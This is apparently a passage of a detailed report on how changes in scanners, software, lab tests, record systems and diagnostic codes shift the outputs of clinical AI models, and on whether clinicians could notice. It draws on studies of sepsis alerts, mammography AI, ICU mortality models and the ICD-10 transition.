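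Because a hospital can't calculate a weekly figure until the week is over, a chart of the share would have raised an alarm on about day 14, and a chart of the count on about day 28. Michigan paused the alerts between these dates, three to four weeks after its first admission. The nurses' complaints therefore led to a pause about as quickly as a weekly chart of the count would have raised an alarm, and more slowly than a chart of the share. The nurses may have started complaining well before the committee acted.

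The early alarm would have been hard to interpret, though. In days 7 to 13 there were 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the baseline average. The share rose because the hospitals had 16% fewer patients than in the last week before the first case. Anyone who investigated would have found no increase in alerts and emptier hospitals, which the staff already knew about. By days 21 to 27 the alarm would have reflected a large increase in the number of alerts, but it still couldn't have shown whether they were correct.

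This test is retrospective and probably overstates how well the chart would have worked. Pooling 24 hospitals smooths out the ordinary variation at each one, so a limit based on Michigan's figures alone, which the table doesn't give, would probably have been wider. Eight weeks is also a short baseline. If weekly figures were independent and normally distributed around a steady average, a new week would exceed a limit estimated from eight earlier weeks by chance about once in 80 weeks, compared with about once in 740 for a limit of three standard deviations when the true average and spread are known.

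### The model after the pause

Singh said that the rise in scores appeared common at many hospitals around the country. In the study, the share of patients who triggered alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones. Wong, Cao and colleagues mention a pause only at Michigan and don't say whether nurses in the other three health systems complained. If nurses there saw a similar increase and didn't complain, a hospital can't assume that its own nurses would report one.

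Hospitals can also reduce alerts without switching them off. After the 2021 validation study, Epic argued that the study had used a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would be appropriate for nurses and attending physicians, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Michigan used the study's threshold on its wards. Ochsner, a US health system, showed interruptive alerts only for patients in the top two of four risk categories, as *Alert to Action* describes. A higher threshold interrupts nurses less often, but it may also hide a shift from them. If scores drift upwards but mostly stay below the threshold, nurses get few extra alerts and have nothing to report.

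Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model, but Michigan later turned it back on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems, including Michigan's, that all used the original version for live alerts until they switched to its successor. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024.

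Epic released version 2 in 2022, replacing the single formula with an ensemble of decision trees. Each hospital in the study adjusted it to its own past patients. Version 2 also has a different prediction target. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that the Sepsis-3 definition had not existed when it developed its first model. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

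Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at all four health systems, but its AUROC at Michigan was 0.82, the lowest of the four. At a threshold that caught 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% of the patients it flagged at Michigan had sepsis. This can't be compared directly with the 12% from 2019, because the studies used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. At such a threshold, about seven of every eight patients flagged at Michigan would still not have sepsis, so nurses could easily fail to notice a few more false alerts.

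Mass General Brigham, one of the other health systems in the 2020 study, has since collected the kind of data that was missing then. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 there from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. They compared the scores with diagnoses from 198,494 hospital encounters, calculated the model's accuracy for each week, and found no drift. They also found that the rate of sepsis depended heavily on the definition used, at 2.9% under Sepsis-3 and 1.2% under the definition that US hospital quality reporting is based on. An alert can therefore be correct under one definition and false under the other.

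## Can clinicians see that a new scanner or laboratory test has changed a model's results?

Clinicians often know that a scanner or test is new, but they are much less likely to see how it has changed a model's results. The nurses at Michigan noticed the extra alerts because each one meant work. Staff would probably also complain if a new scanner made a model flag three times as many patients, but if it made the model flag fewer, they would save time and might never ask why. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have compared AI scores across machines and dates and found large shifts. Clinicians had no chance to find these shifts first, because the AI ran on stored images or in the background and the people reading the scans did not see its output.

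### What image models learn from equipment

An image model receives a scan as a grid of pixel values. Training adjusts its parameters until its output matches the diagnoses attached to past images. Any pattern that correlates with the diagnosis helps, whether it comes from the patient's body or the scanner. Scanners differ in noise, contrast and processing, and radiologists learn to ignore these differences. But if a hospital uses one scanner mainly for its sickest patients, a model can be more accurate on that hospital's images by raising its estimate of disease for every image from that scanner.

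In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used about 23,600 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They trained models to predict 20 things from the image: whether there was a fracture, five patient traits, and 14 facts about the hospital's processes, such as the scanner and the priority of the order. The models identified the scanner almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but fractures only moderately well (0.78).

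Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were alike in other respects, to find out how much of the 0.78 came from the bone itself.

| What the two groups had in common | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner and other hospital processes | 0.52 |

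With everything matched, the model did no better than chance, so it had been predicting fractures almost entirely from factors associated with them. Finlayson and colleagues cite this study to show that a sudden change of scanner could make a model malfunction. That is plausible, but Badgeley and colleagues matched the scanner together with many other variables and never ran the model on a new one. Their model was also weak, trained on only 572 X-rays of fractures, with images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. They repeated the test on another hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching on a shorter list of variables. That model was trained on more fractures and first cropped each image to the hip joint, so dependence on equipment may be avoidable.

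*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives clearer evidence of how the dependence arises. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital system alone gave 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from each of Mount Sinai and NIH.

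Zech and colleagues then varied the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH while keeping the number of images the same. When both had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on their images and 0.641 on Indiana's. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the model's score rose on images from those two systems and fell on images from Indiana.

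People could see some of the clues. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the image archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand. Removing the obvious clues wouldn't have hidden where an image came from, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

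Both studies are several years old, but the problem persists in pathology, where models read scanned slides of tissue. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models, which developers train on large image collections and then adapt to particular tasks. The models' internal representations predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later evaluation of 20 such models found none fully robust to differences between centres. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that the choice of scanner still biased these kinds of models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) proposes extra training on images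 of the same tissue from several scanners.

Pathologists can see some differences between slides from different centres. In the sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), one centre's slides are much more purple than another's. But a pathologist can't tell from a slide's colour whether the model's score for it has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

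### Two shifts in British breast screening

In north-east Scotland, researchers ran a commercial program called Mia on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 55,916 women who had attended routine screening between 2016 and 2019. Mia scores each woman's images between 0 and 1, and women who score at or above a threshold should be recalled for more tests. The images came from five machines of the same make and model, on which the vendor had not evaluated Mia. With the vendor's usual threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, and the excess recalls were due to the threshold.

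The vendor then calculated a new threshold from a sample of local data. With this threshold, the researchers saw the recall rate jump on four of the machines, each on a different date. The technical data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had changed Mia, but its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the machines' old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new software. Separate thresholds for the two versions, 0.27 and 0.43, brought the recall rate down to 13.0%, and Mia still flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found.

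The same upgrade had almost no effect on the radiology staff's results. The first human reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before it and from 2.5% to 7.9% afterwards, and sensitivity and specificity barely changed. From the images alone, readers would have had no reason to think the upgrade mattered. If Mia had been in use, they would have seen many more flags, though the increase might not have had a clear starting date. Eleven readers shared the work, and anyone who read images from all the machines would have seen the flags increase in stages as each machine was upgraded.

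Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a shift while testing Google's mammography system in the National Health Service. They ran it at 12 London sites during the winter of 2023–24 without letting it influence any decision. The new images did not resemble those from about 2016 that they had used to set its thresholds. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* notes that such thresholds rest on the assumption that new images will resemble the old ones.

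After about two weeks, the study team compared the AI's recall rates with those of the first human readers. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had wanted a gap of no more than two percentage points. New thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%, while the readers recalled 4.7% at both services, so only the first service met the target.

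Kelly and colleagues used recall rates rather than wait for outcomes, because some cancers that a reader or an AI misses come to light only at the next screening, three years later in the UK. Recall rates are quick to collect, but a change in them can have several causes. Kelly and colleagues suggest newer machines, more selective human readers and a different mix of patients, and their prospective data don't separate these. In their older images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an earlier Hologic model, which suggests that the machines were a cause. The Scottish machines were also Selenia Dimensions, so two companies' programs flagged too many women on the same equipment. Recall rates also varied so much from week to week that even a team looking for drift found it hard to track.

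### More flags or fewer

In both British cases the AI flagged too many women. A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and 5% of these women score above the threshold, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations above their average. If new scanner software raises every score by 0.61 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.035 standard deviations above the new average, and 15% of healthy women exceed it. If the software instead lowers every score by the same amount, the threshold is 2.255 standard deviations above the new average, and about 1.2% exceed it.

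Women with cancer have higher scores than healthy women. If their average is 2.5 standard deviations higher and the spread is the same, 10,000 healthy women and 80 women with cancer would have the following results.

| | Healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 500 | 64 | 16 | 11% |
| All scores rise by 0.61 | 1,503 | 74 | 6 | 5% |
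| All scores fall by 0.61 | 121 | 48 | 32 | 28% |

The fall doubles the number of cancers the AI misses, but the AI seems to its users to have improved, because it flags fewer women and a larger share of those it flags have cancer. A radiologist could still notice the change if she kept finding cancers that the AI hadn't flagged. If she read 5,000 mammograms a year and found every cancer herself, she would see about 16 such cancers a year instead of 8. She would be less likely to notice if the AI's low scores led her to dismiss suspicious areas.

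In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report a real example of scores that are too low, though the difference is between machines rather than over time. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 stored examinations from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. With the same threshold for all three types, the results differed sharply between them.

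| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Flagged by the AI | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sent to a consensus conference by radiologists | 5.4% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| Cancers found at screening | 62 | 20 | 33 |
| Of these, not flagged by the AI | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Philips scores were still about ten points lower after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, so differences between the patients don't explain the gap. An executive at the company that makes the program told Blum's team that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and they suspect that it was trained on too few from Philips. The exact miss rate is uncertain because there were only 33 cancers on the Philips machines, but the gap in scores is far too large to be chance.

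Of the three makes of machine, the AI's flagging rate would have looked most reasonable on the Philips machines. It was close to the rate at which radiologists sent cases to a consensus conference, where they discuss mammograms that at least one of them found abnormal. Anyone who judged the AI by the workload it created would have complained about the Siemens and GE machines, where it missed far fewer cancers. Blum and colleagues say that the screening programme and its radiologists did not initially know about the differences in scores. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machines helped, but the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on a machine like this.

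If an AI reported normal scans on its own, no radiologist would catch what it missed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. This works less well for a rare disease. In the example above, 500 unflagged mammograms would contain 0.8 cancers on average before the fall in scores and 1.6 after it, too small a difference to detect. The drop in the total number of flags, from 564 to 169, is a much better warning, but someone has to count the flags and treat a drop as a possible fault.

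### Images that look normal to radiologists

The Scottish upgrade affected Mia but not the human readers. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined whether this happens more generally, using 28,278 mammograms from one US health system. It tested whether the accuracy of radiologists and of AI models from a public competition varied with seven features of how staff took each image, such as the X-ray exposure and how firmly the machine compressed the breast.

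The AI models and the radiologists were both sensitive to settings such as exposure and compression, but often to different ones. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, the specificity of the combined AI models fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. With greater compression, the radiologists' specificity fell by 1.3 points, while the AI's did not change significantly. These are associations in past data, and exposure may partly reflect something else about the patient, although the analysis adjusts for several clinical factors.

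A fall of 4.5 points means 45 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. A radiologist would probably see nothing wrong with a high-exposure image, and it would be fine for her own reading. Her sense of how difficult an image is to read is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is for the AI.

### A blood test that doctors had to relearn

Changes in laboratory tests can be easier to recognise when they also affect how doctors interpret the results. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle into the blood, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. Newer, high-sensitivity tests detect much smaller amounts. Finlayson and colleagues cite a paper by Vaz and colleagues on the difficulty doctors had adapting to the newer tests. A positive result on the older tests almost always meant a heart attack, but the newer tests can be positive for various reasons.

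Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. The older test is positive in 90 of them and in 45 of the other 900, so 67% of patients who test positive are having a heart attack (90 of 135). The newer test is positive in 99 of the 100 and in 300 of the other 900, so 25% of patients who test positive are having a heart attack (99 of 399). A model that takes "troponin detected, yes or no" as an input and learned from the older results will overestimate the risk for patients who test positive on the newer test.

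A doctor who has learned that a positive troponin result means less than it used to can work out that such a model will overestimate the risk, even before seeing a wrong score. The Scottish readers couldn't have predicted the change in Mia's results this way, because the software upgrade didn't require them to relearn anything. The doctor also has to know that the model uses troponin, and in what form. If the laboratory also switches from nanograms per millilitre to nanograms per litre, a result of 0.04 becomes 40. She reads the unit along with the number, but a program that takes only the number would treat this as a thousandfold rise.

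Finlayson and colleagues say that models need updating for the new tests, but they don't describe a model that failed because of the tests or a doctor who noticed such a failure. The example is good evidence that clinicians learn about some equipment changes, but weaker evidence that they would connect those changes to a model.

### Radiographers, physicists and laboratory staff

Bedside staff are unlikely to learn about most equipment changes because they see the scan or the blood result but not the machine that produced it. Radiographers operate the scanners, so they will know about a new machine and may know about a software upgrade. Medical physicists test the machines and help set the radiation dose, as in the Mayo Clinic's stroke program. Laboratory staff know when a new test comes into use, and laboratories commonly run the old and new tests on the same blood samples before they switch.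 Whoever maintains a model could run it on both sets of results and compare the scores before any patient's care depends on the new test.

These groups can report that something has changed, but their usual checks don't show how the change will affect a model's results. The Scottish machines all met the national quality standards for breast screening, yet Mia's recall rate roughly tripled. Repairing the model also takes more data than many screening centres would find easy to collect. The vendor used 16,204 screening examinations, including 200 confirmed cancers, to set the local threshold, and needed 35 more cancer cases from after the upgrade.

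*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, advises them to report implausible AI results. It also advises departments to decide in advance which events, such as a major software change, require them to reassess a tool and perhaps suspend it. This second rule is better suited to equipment changes because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a wrong result. In Scotland, it would have prompted a check at the first upgrade. A similar rule for new machines would have prompted one for the Philips devices in Switzerland, where the low number of flags gave no one reason to complain.

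*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* says that radiology departments often rely on informal user feedback, occasional audits and incident reports, which may not reveal new problems promptly. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), who have put 17 of their own algorithms into radiology practice at the Mayo Clinic, where they work, found few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring. There is correspondingly little evidence on how often radiographers or physicists report a change that turns out to affect a model's results.

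An effective check would compare the model's scores before and after the change, separately for each machine, and the person who made the change can supply its date. The Scottish researchers had the scores but had to search the image files for the cause. A radiographer's note of each upgrade would have saved them the search. Software can also detect some changes in images automatically. But a radiographer who knew every upgrade date would still have needed someone with access to Mia's scores to learn that its recall rate had tripled.

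## Can clinicians see the effects of a record-system update or new diagnostic codes?

Clinicians almost always notice a new record system or a new set of diagnostic codes, because they have to learn to use it. But they rarely see how the change affects a clinical model, since they can't see the program that passes data from the record to the model. The Scottish radiographers were in much the same position with their software upgrades. Researchers have found large changes in models' inputs after such switches, in one case large enough to ruin the models. But they worked from archived records, insurance claims and scores that clinicians never saw, so they could not observe whether clinicians would have noticed.

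### What an update can change

A record system stores each measurement with a label, a unit and a time. An update can stop a measurement from reaching the model even though staff still see it displayed as before.

| What changes | Example | What the nurse sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The label for heart rate changes from 211 to 220045 | "Heart rate 112" | Nothing under 211, as if nobody had measured it |
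| Unit | The database stores temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit | "38.5 °C (101.3 °F)" | 38.5, which it treats as Fahrenheit |
| Timing | The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal arrives a day after the result | The result, which she can judge for herself | A result without a flag |
| Mapping | Two programs translate the same ward code differently | The name of the ward | The wrong location |

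The temperature example is invented, but researchers have documented the other three kinds of mismatch. An error that large is fairly easy to catch automatically, because no living patient has a body temperature of 38.5 °F. A missing value is harder to catch because most patients don't have most tests, so a model has to treat gaps as normal.

### From CareVue to MetaVision

In 2008, the intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched their record software from Philips CareVue to MetaVision. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used the hospital's archive to test how the switch would have affected a model. They trained models to predict whether a patient would die in the unit, using data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. The inputs were the patient's sex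 and race and hourly values for 181 laboratory results and vital signs.

The heart-rate labels in the table differ because CareVue and MetaVision gave the same measurement different item numbers. A model trained on CareVue records had learned how item 211 relates to the risk of death. After the switch to MetaVision, item 211 was always empty, and the model had not been trained on item 220045. For the first patients in MetaVision, it had little usable information except sex and race.

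For each test year, Nestor and colleagues trained four types of model on patients from all earlier years, then tested them on that year's patients. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC between 2003, the first test year, and any later year.

| Type of model | Every item number separate | Equivalent items grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
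| Random forest (an average over many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A fall of 0.29 would take a model from a respectable 0.85 to 0.56, little better than chance. With separate item numbers, accuracy dropped sharply in 2008, and most of the models did not recover quickly even when the researchers retrained them on records from the new system. Finlayson and colleagues describe the switch as "subtly altering" how the software recorded identical measurements. The change would have been subtle to a nurse, because a heart rate of 112 meant the same in either program even though every label in the database had changed.

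The second column shows the results after Nestor and colleagues sorted the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, converted them to common units and averaged them. Heart rate became one input regardless of which program had recorded it, and glucose readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood were also combined into one. The same grouping reduced the random forest's largest fall on a second task, predicting stays of more than three days, from 0.10 to 0.03. An automatic method that matched items by their written descriptions helped only some of the models. The grouping required knowledge of which tests measure the same thing, and Nestor and colleagues expect that any other record system would need its own grouping, with advice from clinical experts. Clinicians could give that advice before a switch, which would help more than reporting incorrect scores afterwards.

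Intensive-care doctors might have noticed the failure if the random forest had been in use. With only sex and race to distinguish patients, the model would probably have given them similar scores, and a doctor could have seen that her sickest patient scored about the same as one who was ready to leave. Few updates are so drastic, though. If an update renamed one measurement out of 181, the scores would still vary sensibly from patient to patient. The missing values would also look ordinary, since 78% of the hourly values were missing even after the researchers had grouped the items.

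### The same patients through two data feeds

Replacing the whole record system is an extreme case. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured a milder mismatch at the University of Michigan. Their model estimated each inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They had built it from the hospital's research database, which receives records between a day and a week late and after extensive processing. To run every day, the model needed a faster feed, with a delay of less than eight hours.

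Its accuracy could therefore change between 2019–20 and 2020–21 because the patients and their care might have changed, or because the new feed might have delivered different data about them. To separate the two effects, Ötles and colleagues later extracted the 2020–21 data again, this time from the research database. They then had two datasets for the same patients in the same year, which differed only in the route the data had taken.

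| Year and source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUROC fell by 0.011 overall, from 0.778 to 0.767. The passage of a year raised it slightly, from 0.778 to 0.783, and the live feed then lowered it by 0.016. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. Nearly all of its deterioration was due to the year, and very little to the feed.

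The fall in AUROC is small, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.033 to 0.056) includes zero, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence of harm. The Brier scores also look poor for such a rare infection. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 0.7% would score about 0.007, so this model's outputs were unsuitable as literal probabilities.

Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and database versions for at least one patient on one day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Medication history mattered most. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live medication history with the database version, using data from the first half of the study, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. They also found that the record system sent the same ward locations to both feeds, which then processed them inconsistently.

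Some of the mismatch came from habits familiar to nurses and doctors. Doctors cancel or change medication orders, and staff may chart vital signs late and backdate them. But clinicians would not know that a model had counted a cancelled order as if the patient had received the drug. Ötles and colleagues addressed this by replacing medication orders with records of the drugs patients received. A nurse could have suggested this change if shown the list of inputs.

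Clinicians never saw this model's scores. If they had, they could easily have noticed the days when the feed failed and produced no scores. These failures explain most of the worst errors. The two versions' risk scores differed by more than 0.5 for 46 hospital stays, and in 41 of them the live feed had been down for much of the stay. The rest of the change would have been almost impossible to see. Positive predictive value fell from 3.6% in the first year to 2.6% in the second, or from about one correct flag in 28 to one in 38.

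### The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10

On 1 October 2015 the United States replaced the ninth revision of its diagnosis codes with the tenth. The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only about 5% of the old ones had an exact equivalent. Few models use so many codes individually, so grouping software usually sorts them into dozens or hundreds of categories, such as "diabetes with chronic complications", and the model receives the category. A patient's category can therefore change even when her illness and her doctor's opinion of it stay the same.

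In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied the October 2015 switch to new diagnostic codes, using insurance claims from 2010 to 2017. The claims covered more than 18 million people each month, all privately insured and under 65. The switch was almost immediate, with 99.8% of that October's diagnoses using the new codes. For each diagnostic category, they fitted a trend to the share of people with a diagnosis in it and tested for a jump in the month of the switch.

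| Grouping system | Categories | Jumped by 20% or more |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization chapters | 19 | 0 |
| US health department (HHS), used to share funds between health plans | 127 | 20 (16%) |
| AHRQ, used in research and quality measurement | 282 | 46 (16%) |

Finlayson and colleagues cite this study as finding that one in six diagnostic categories shifted, which is true of only two of the three grouping systems. All three grouped the same codes, so the size of the shift depended on the grouping. Under the HHS system, recorded heart attacks rose by 132% at the changeover because the category began to include a type of heart attack it had previously excluded. The AHRQ system had included that type all along, and its count barely changed. A cardiologist would have had no reason to suspect either result, since she was seeing the same number of heart attacks as before.

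In the HHS system, diabetes with chronic complications rose by about 25 people per 10,000 a month, while diabetes without complications fell by about 22. This suggests that most of the increase came from reclassifying the same people. According to Ellis and colleagues, one reason is that doctors used to record diabetes and low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia) as two separate codes, but ICD-10 has a single code for the combination, which the HHS system counts as a complication.

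Moves like this can make a model wrong about people in both categories. In an invented example, 1,000 people have diabetes. Of these, 600 have no complications and a 2% risk of a hospital admission within a year, 200 have had hypoglycaemia and have an 8% risk, and 200 have damaged kidneys or eyes and a 20% risk. If the hypoglycaemia group counts as uncomplicated, the average risks in the uncomplicated and complicated categories are 3.5% and 20%. Counting it as complicated lowers them to 2% and 14%, although nobody's health has changed. A model that still uses the old averages will predict 101 admissions (21 + 80) when 68 occur. Butler and colleagues describe a similar movement of patients between cancer stages, which doctors call the Will Rogers phenomenon, after more sensitive tests come into use.

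Ellis and colleagues did not run a clinical model across the transition to the new codes, and most categories did not jump by 20%. A clinician who warned that the new codes threatened every model would have been right about some of them, but the hospital would have had to check how each model grouped its codes to find out which.

### When a patient loses a code

Losing a code can have a large effect on one patient's score without making it look odd. Many clinical models are logistic regressions, which add up weights on the scale of log-odds:

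ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.8 × (1 if the record contains the code, otherwise 0) + other terms

Suppose a sepsis model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of any patient with a code for chronic kidney disease. A patient with that code and a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If her new ICD-10 code doesn't map to the model's kidney-disease variable, the model no longer adds the 0.8, which multiplies her odds by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45. Her odds fall to 0.112, a risk of about 10%.

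She still has kidney disease and is as likely as before to develop sepsis. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, her nurse used to get an alert and now doesn't. If the nurse looks up the score and sees 10%, that is believable for someone with a fever. Following up a few such patients wouldn't help much either, because the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk is seldom visible in so few cases.

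The nurse would have a much better chance of noticing the error if the screen listed the score's inputs. Anyone who had read the notes of even one patient with chronic kidney disease would see that the entry "Chronic kidney disease: no" was wrong.

The drop may not happen on the day of the transition either. If the model searches the past year's records, an ICD-9 code from June 2015 still counts until June 2016. Patients would then lose the variable one at a time over the following year, after staff had stopped thinking about the new codes.

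### What the person choosing the code knows

Doctors often type a few words and choose from the matching diagnoses the record system offers, rather than picking a code from the catalogue. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, compared the year before the switch to ICD-10-CM with the year after in ten US health systems with more than eight million members. Seven of eight groups of mental health diagnoses showed no break at the switch. Diagnoses in the eighth group, psychosis other than schizophrenia and related disorders, fell from 48 to 33 people per 100,000 a month, with the largest drop among those aged 65 or over.

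Stewart and colleagues then examined the search terms at two of the health systems. At one with a large drop, 31 descriptions had led to the ICD-9 code for unspecified psychosis. Eleven of them contained "confusion" and five contained "dementia". After the transition, only 16 of the 31 led to the equivalent ICD-10 code, while descriptions with "confusion" or "dementia" led to codes such as disorientation, or to no code. At a system with a small drop, 13 of the 14 descriptions had already contained "psychosis", so few were likely to move to other codes.

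Stewart and colleagues did not review patients' charts, so they offer the change in search terms as a hypothesis. If they are right, a doctor could have typed "confusion" for similar patients in September and October 2015 and got a different code each month. She may well have noticed that the October code was better, because a confused 80-year-old with an infection is not usually psychotic, but she would have had little reason to report an improvement. However, a model trained on the old codes would have linked "psychosis" partly with elderly, confused patients, who no longer received that code.

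A clinician who chooses codes would have known the date of the transition, which new codes the menu offered, and whether the code she picked suited her patient. She would not have known how a model grouped or weighted that code, or which codes her colleagues were choosing. The people who maintained the search terms and the mappings were better placed to anticipate the problem, because they could have listed every description whose code was about to change.

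### Sepsis codes and payment

Codes also change meaning when hospitals have a reason to use them differently. Since 2007, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has tied its payments for hospital stays more closely to the recorded severity of illness. *Impact of Policies on the Rise in Sepsis Incidence, 2000-2010* (Gohil, Cao and colleagues, 2016) examined Californian hospital stays before and after Medicare issued guidance on sepsis codes and this payment system. Finlayson and colleagues report from this study a doubling of non-severe sepsis and a 3.8-fold rise in sepsis on admission, alongside the 2.8-fold rise in severe sepsis.

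A hospital's coding department would find a jump of that size hard to overlook, but a slower change at two Boston hospitals would have been much easier to miss. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) compared the codes for organ failure with patients' laboratory results and treatment in 191,695 hospital stays with a suspected infection between 2005 and 2013. For acute kidney failure, it used a fixed and fairly strict threshold for the rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

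| Acute kidney failure | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients meeting the creatinine criterion who had the code | 59.3% | 87.5% |
| Patients with the code who met the criterion | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Average rise in creatinine among patients with the code | 1.99 mg/dL | 1.49 mg/dL |

By 2013 staff were missing fewer serious cases and also recording many milder ones. Rhee and colleagues think hospitals wanted to document patients' illnesses better and to receive the higher payments available for complex patients. The codes for milder cases could still be correct, since a small rise in creatinine can be a real injury. But the code usually meant severe kidney failure in 2005, and by 2013 it usually didn't. This change is concept shift, and it would tend to make a model fitted in 2005 overestimate the risk of patients given the code in 2013.

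Doctors and coders would have known about any campaign for fuller documentation, because it would have required them to write more, and they could have reported it as an upstream change. The drift itself was too slow to notice, because the average rise in creatinine changed by only about 0.06 mg/dL a year. Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving a model the creatinine results themselves, which don't depend on billing decisions.

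Coding incentives can also distort the data that a hospital would use to check a model. *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* reports that coded sepsis at one hospital rose by 9.7% a year while the share of patients with signs of body-wide inflammation fell by 1.8% a year. If a committee judged a sepsis model by the codes, the model would seem to miss more cases each year even if its accuracy had not changed. Nurses who thought the model was working as well as before could then be right, despite the committee's misleading figures.

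### AI-written notes and changes to the model itself

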